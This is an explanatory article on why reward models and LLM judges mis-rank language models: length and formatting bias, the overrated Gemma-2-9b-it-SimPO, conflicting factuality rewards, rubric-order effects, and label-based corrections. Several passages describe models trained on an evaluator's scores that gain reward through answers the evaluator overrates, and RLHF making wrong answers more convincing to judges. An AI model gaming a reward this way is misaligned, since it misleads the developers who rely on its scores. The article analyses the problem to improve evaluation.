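This evaluator judges single answers very well, scoring a correct answer above a wrong one to the same question unless the wrong one is more than 2,000 words longer. It still ranks the two models wrongly, because model 2's longer answers raise its score on every prompt, while the 4-point difference in accuracy affects only a few. A high score on a benchmark such as RM-Bench therefore doesn't guarantee that a reward model can rank two similar language models correctly.

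More test prompts do not help. Suppose the difference between the two models' scores on a single prompt has a standard deviation of 0.6. The standard error of the average difference is then 0.6 divided by the square root of the number of prompts. Adding prompts shrinks this error, but the expected difference stays at 0.035 in favour of model 2.

| Prompts | Chance that the more accurate model ranks first |
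|---|---|
| 100 | 28% |
| 805 (as in AlpacaEval) | 5% |
| 10,000 | less than one in a million |

When an evaluator scores correct answers below wrong ones, noise sometimes still puts the fine-tuned models in the right order by chance if there are few prompts. As the number of prompts grows, the evaluator ranks them in the wrong order almost every time, and a narrow confidence interval makes the result look reliable.

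### When a shared bias cancels

A bias that affects every model can still distort their relative ranking, although people sometimes argue that it cancels. In the inequality above, it cancels only if the two models write answers of equal length. Bias toward any other feature that the evaluator rewards, such as bold type or a confident tone, cancels only if both models' answers show that feature to the same degree. Fein and colleagues found that rewards also vary with how closely an answer resembles the style of particular language models, and style is harder to match than length.

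Fine-tuning tends to create differences in formatting. Zhang and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B with DPO on rewards from three of their deliberately biased reward models and from the one without added bias. With each of the four, the trained model used more bold type and lists. When they started from a version of Llama 3 that used less formatting, PPO and repeated rounds of DPO with fresh answers increased the formatting more than a single round of DPO did. One should therefore expect the bias to remain when comparing a fine-tuned model with its parent.

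The error is larger when a model has trained on the evaluator's own scores. If quality rises half as much as the reward, as in Gao and colleagues' random-noise example, a gain of 1.0 in reward includes 0.5 from answers that the reward model overrates. A model that gained 0.6 in quality by another method is better, but it ranks lower because its score rises by only 0.6.

Switching to a second reward model helps to the extent that its errors are different. If its errors have a correlation of ρ with the first one's and the same variance, the optimised model's score rises by

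0.5 + 0.5 × ρ.

The optimised model still ranks above the better model whenever ρ exceeds 0.2. Two reward models trained on the same preference data could easily share that much error.

### A small model that outscored larger ones

In *CHARM*, Zhu, Tan and colleagues (2026) had five reward models score chatbots' answers to the AlpacaEval prompts, then compared those scores with the chatbots' Elo scores on Chatbot Arena, which are based on human votes. Chatbots with higher Elo scores generally received higher rewards.

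The main exception was Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO, which reward models often scored above models that users clearly preferred. It is a version of Google's 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 chat model that researchers trained further with SimPO, a method related to DPO. Users' votes gave it an Elo score of 1216, compared with 1272 for OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, so it would be expected to win 42% of comparisons between the two.

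Zhu and colleagues measure the disagreement with a "mismatch degree":

mismatch = |win rate from rewards − win rate from votes| / max(win rate from votes, 1 − win rate from votes).

A 2024 Skywork reward model had a mismatch of 0.639 on this pair. Multiplying by 0.58 gives a difference of 37 points, so the model's scores implied that the Gemma model would win about 79% of the time. Scores from three of the other reward models implied 71–74%. The fifth reward model had a mismatch of only 0.162.

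Gemma-2-9b-it without the SimPO training had a mismatch of 0.155 under the same Skywork reward model, and two Llama 3.1 models and a large Qwen model were each below 0.1. Most of the error must therefore come from something about the SimPO version's answers. Real gains in popularity can't account for the difference, because the model's Elo score already includes any improvement that voters noticed.

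When Zhu and colleagues ranked all 228 models in the AlpacaEval collection by average reward, many near the top were small, preference-trained models with about 7 billion parameters. The researchers suspect that shared training methods or data sets explain this, but they did not test either possibility.

The mismatch also varied by type of question. It was 0.894 on factual questions, which implies a win rate of about 94% for the Gemma model, and 0.322 on mathematics and reasoning, which implies about 61%. Both calculations use the model's overall Elo score as the standard, so the true mismatch on factual questions is smaller if users rate the model unusually highly on them. Still, a 94% win rate against GPT-4o mini on factual questions is hard to believe for a model with 9 billion parameters.

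Judge models made the same kind of error to very different degrees. Zhu and colleagues had six of them compare the Gemma model with DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model, on 1,000 prompts. The reported mismatches imply that voters would prefer DeepSeek-V3 about 71% of the time. Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-8B chose it 34% of the time, and an ordinary Llama model chose it 50% of the time. Two reasoning models, Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-R1, chose it 76% and 78% of the time. DeepSeek-R1 may have favoured a model from its own developer, but this wouldn't explain the Qwen result. Reasoning before the verdict may therefore help, although two models are too few to establish this.

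To correct the mismatch, *CHARM* adds a constant to all the Gemma model's scores so that the model's average win rate against GPT-4o mini matches the votes. It then uses the adjusted scores to relabel the preference pairs and trains the reward model further on them. For the Skywork model, this cut the mismatch to 0.03 and raised accuracy on RM-Bench's chat questions from 68.7% to 73.9%. Accuracy on mathematics and programming rose by about a point or less.

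The correction may have gone too far on some features, because a penalty on everything that one model writes also penalises harmless features of its style. Emojis appeared 2.4 times as often in the chosen answers as in the rejected ones before the correction, and 0.6 times as often after it.

### Adjusting a leaderboard for length and formatting

AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate uses a regression to reduce the effect of length. In a simple regression of this kind,

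P(model beats reference) = σ(skill + c × difference in length),

and the adjusted win rate is the prediction when the difference is zero. An evaluator could add terms for bold type, lists or headings in the same way. The method removes only the features that someone thought to include. If longer answers are also more often correct, it may remove some of that advantage too.

Controlling for length did not correct the Gemma model's rank. The table compares the length-controlled win rates that Zhu and colleagues collected with the win rates implied by Elo scores. Both are against the same reference, a GPT-4 model from November 2023.

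| Model | Win rate implied by votes | AlpacaEval win rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 55% | 57.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | 53% | 50.7% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 53% | 39.3% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 50% | 40.5% |
| Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO | 45% | 72.4% |

The two columns come from different prompts, so a gap of a few points means little. One model's 27-point gap, which moves it from last place in this table to first, means more. If the regression worked as intended, length explains none of that gap.

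Zhang and colleagues tried a correction for formatting by ranking eight chatbots on AlpacaEval prompts, first with an ordinary reward model and then with one they had trained to ignore bold type and lists.

| Model | Rank with ordinary reward model | Rank with debiased reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 1 | 2 |
| Llama 3 70B | 2 | 5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3 | 1 |
| Llama 3 8B, further trained with WPO | 4 | 6 |
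| Claude 3 Opus | 5 | 4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 6 | 8 |
| OpenPipe mixture based on GPT-4 Turbo | 7 | 3 |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8 | 7 |

Every model's rank changed, and 9 of the 28 pairs switched order. All four Llama models fell, while the Claude and GPT-4 models rose. The ordinary reward model had ranked the plain Llama 3 8B above GPT-4, which is hard to defend on any measure of knowledge.

The debiased order is more plausible, but there is no answer key to check it against. It still ranks a small Llama model, fine-tuned with a preference method called WPO, above GPT-4. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their reward model favours Llama answers because it is itself built from Llama. They calculated the ranks with an Elo method that updates scores after each match, so the scores can depend on the order of the matches. Moves of one place are therefore weak evidence.

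### The same outputs under different rewards

Rewards designed for factual accuracy also disagree about which model is best. Amatya and colleagues trained models with published factuality methods, including FactAlign, which uses labels for whole answers and for single sentences. They then scored the models' answers with every method's reward. They divided rewards by answer length, which makes no sense for FAITH's one-word answers, so they left those answers out but still used FAITH's reward to score the other models.

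| Reward | Highest-scoring model | Lowest-scoring model |
|---|---|---|
| FLAME | Untrained model | FactGRPO |
| FactAlign | FactAlign | FactGRPO |
| KnowRL | FLAME | FactGRPO |
| FAITH | FLAME | FactGRPO |
| FactGRPO | FactGRPO | All others, tied |

When the models were scored with five different rewards, four different models came first. The model trained with FactGRPO came first under its own reward and last under the other four. It came first because FactGRPO's reward gives −1 to any answer without the required reasoning format, which the other models had never learned. FLAME's reward scored the untrained model significantly higher than the model trained with FLAME.

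Some of the other differences are too small to be reliable, such as FLAME's lead under the FAITH reward, which was not statistically significant. FactGRPO's last places are more informative, because three of the four rewards scored it significantly below the untrained model. But a developer who looked only at FactGRPO's reward would have concluded that the training had clearly worked.

Changing the judge caused much less trouble on a test that has reference answers. Amatya and colleagues graded the models on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, first with GPT-4o and then with the open model gpt-oss-120b.

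| Model | Accuracy according to GPT-4o | Accuracy according to gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| FactAlign | 43.5% | 46.9% |
| FLAME | 42.4% | 47.1% |
| Untrained | 41.6% | 46.6% |
| KnowRL | 40.3% | 45.9% |
| FactGRPO | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| FAITH | 17.0% | 18.6% |

The second judge was more lenient and changed up to a third of a model's grades. As expected from the inequality, the gap of almost 20 points between KnowRL and FactGRPO hardly changed, while FactAlign and FLAME, which were about a point apart, swapped places.

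The choice of evidence can matter as much as the choice of judge. When the researchers checked claims in biographies against Wikipedia instead of web search results, precision fell by about 20 points for the models that wrote long answers. FLAME and FactGRPO went from ranking below the untrained model to ranking above it.

### How a judge's instructions affect the order

A judge's scores also depend on details of its instructions that are unrelated to the answers. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, gave six open models a rubric describing the scores from 1 to 5 and varied the order in which it listed them. Some models chose the score listed first too often, and others chose the last too often.

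The researchers then ranked four answers to each prompt in two ways. One used the standard order ten times, and the other averaged the scores over ten different orders. The two methods ranked different answers first on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and the data set. Even for gpt-oss-120b, which had the weakest overall preference for any position, the top answer differed on 21% to 38% of prompts.

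Ties may explain part of this. A judge that gives whole-number scores will often give two of four answers the same score, and averaging the scores over several orderings of the answers separates them. The top answer can then change even if their order doesn't strongly affect the scores.

In a separate experiment, Xu and colleagues had the judges score several criteria at once, such as coherence and relevance, and varied the order of the criteria. One criterion's average score shifted by as much as 0.8 points on the five-point scale.

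These experiments rank answers, so they don't measure how often two models would swap places on a leaderboard. If the order of the options raises every model's scores by the same amount, their ranking doesn't change. Random changes on individual prompts also tend to average out. The instability matters more for best-of-N, where the judge chooses one answer to a single prompt.

Averaging judgements over ten different orders improved agreement with human ratings. Repeating the judgement ten times in the standard order achieved only 8% of that improvement, while using three different orders achieved 70%.

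### What agreement with human votes can establish

People usually defend automatic rankings by saying that they agree well with human ones. Zhu and colleagues cite a rank correlation of 98% between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena. For the 24 models whose scores they list, the rank correlation between the length-controlled win rate and the Elo score is 0.93, even with the Gemma model ranked eight places too high.

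Much of that agreement comes from comparing very unequal models. The list runs from a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, at 990 Elo points, to GPT-4o, at 1285. Among the nine highest-rated models, which lie within 69 points of one another, the rank correlation is 0.03. Excluding Gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO raises it to 0.47. Both figures are imprecise because they are based on so few models, but they are more relevant than 0.93 to a developer choosing between several good candidates.

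Even close agreement with human votes would not show that the evaluator's ranking is correct, because voters have biases too. In a set of about 50,000 Chatbot Arena votes that Zhang and colleagues examined, the preferred answers averaged 192 words and the others 160. Preferred answers also contained bold type and lists more often. Some of this difference is legitimate, since better models may write fuller answers. But if voters and the evaluator both reward length, the two rankings can match and both be wrong.

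An experiment by Zhu and colleagues gives more direct evidence that votes are a poor substitute for checked answers. They trained the Skywork reward model further on 55,000 real comparisons from Chatbot Arena. Its accuracy on RM-Bench's chat questions, where the wrong answer contains a planted factual error, fell from 68.7% to 56.9%, and its average over the whole benchmark fell from 69.9% to 60.4%. The researchers tried only one short training run, so a more careful one might do less damage.

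Agreement with user votes shows that an evaluator can predict which models users like, at least when the models differ widely. Stronger models usually know more and write better, so such a ranking will often also rank them by accuracy. But it is little help in telling which model is more accurate when one has improved its style and another its knowledge.

### Correcting a ranking with true labels

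To find out which model is more accurate, someone has to check at least some answers against the facts. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) criticises evaluations that treat a judge's output as the truth. It builds the judge's error rates into the estimate instead. Let t be the share of correct answers that the judge accepts and f the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The share it accepts overall is then

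accepted = t × accuracy + f × (1 − accuracy),

so that

accuracy = (accepted − f) / (t − f).

If a judge accepts correct answers at a higher rate than wrong ones, and both rates are the same for two models, the model with more accepted answers is the more accurate one. A judge that accepts many wrong answers can therefore still rank models correctly.

A judge can rank a less accurate model above a more accurate one if the less accurate model's wrong answers are more convincing. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of correct answers from both models, but 41% of the first model's wrong answers and 65% of the second's. These wrong-answer rates are from before and after RLHF in the reading experiment by Wen and colleagues. If the first model is 80% accurate and the second is 76% accurate, the judge accepts 80.2% of the first model's answers and 84.0% of the second's. A developer who estimated the judge's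 error rates only on the first model would not discover the mistake.

True labels for each model's answers solve this, but collecting them takes a lot of work. To distinguish 80% accuracy from 76%, with the difference equal to two standard errors, someone has to check about 860 answers per model. Adding a judge's verdicts on many other answers can reduce that number, though by less than one might hope if the judge is no better than the models it grades.

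If a model is right 80% of the time, a judge that accepts every answer is wrong 20% of the time, and its verdicts give no information about which answers are correct. The most informative judge with the same error rate never accepts a wrong answer, so all its mistakes are rejections of correct ones. It accepts 60% of the answers, all of them correct, and rejects 40%, half of which are correct.

Without the judge, the variance of correctness is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16. With its verdicts, uncertainty remains only about the rejected answers, and the variance is 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10. The number of true labels needed for a given precision falls in proportion, by 37.5%. For a model with accuracy p of at least one half, the same calculation gives

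share of labels still needed = 1 / (2p),

which is never below one half. So even with unlimited free verdicts, a judge that errs at least as often as the model it grades can save at most half of the true labels. (This leaves out judges so bad that reversing their verdicts would help.) In the comparison of 80% with 76%, the best such judges would reduce the 860 answers per model to about 550.

The limit does not apply to a judge that is more accurate than the model, for example because it has a reference answer. It is most restrictive for the newest models, because developers may have no stronger judge for them.

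### When a ranking holds

A developer can estimate the smallest gap that an evaluator can resolve. Scoring correct and wrong answers of similar style to the same questions gives a. Scoring concise and padded versions of the same answers gives b. The accuracy gap between two models then has to exceed

(b / a) × difference in average length,

plus similar terms for any other feature on which the models differ and the evaluator is biased. In practice these effects vary with the type of question, so the gap should be well above the estimate.

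Rankings are most reliable when the models answer the same prompts, are judged under the same instructions, and give responses of similar length and format. Two versions of one model that differ only in their factual training data may nearly meet these conditions, but a model before and after preference training usually doesn't.

When an evaluator compares two fine-tuned models, neither should have been trained on its scores, or on those of a reward model that shares its data or base model. If one was, its score overstates its quality by an amount the leaderboard doesn't show. A second evaluator from a different family is a useful check, because a lead that disappears under it probably came from the first evaluator's errors. Even if both evaluators rank the models in the same order, they may share a bias, so claims about accuracy also require checking a sample of each model's answers for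 correctness.
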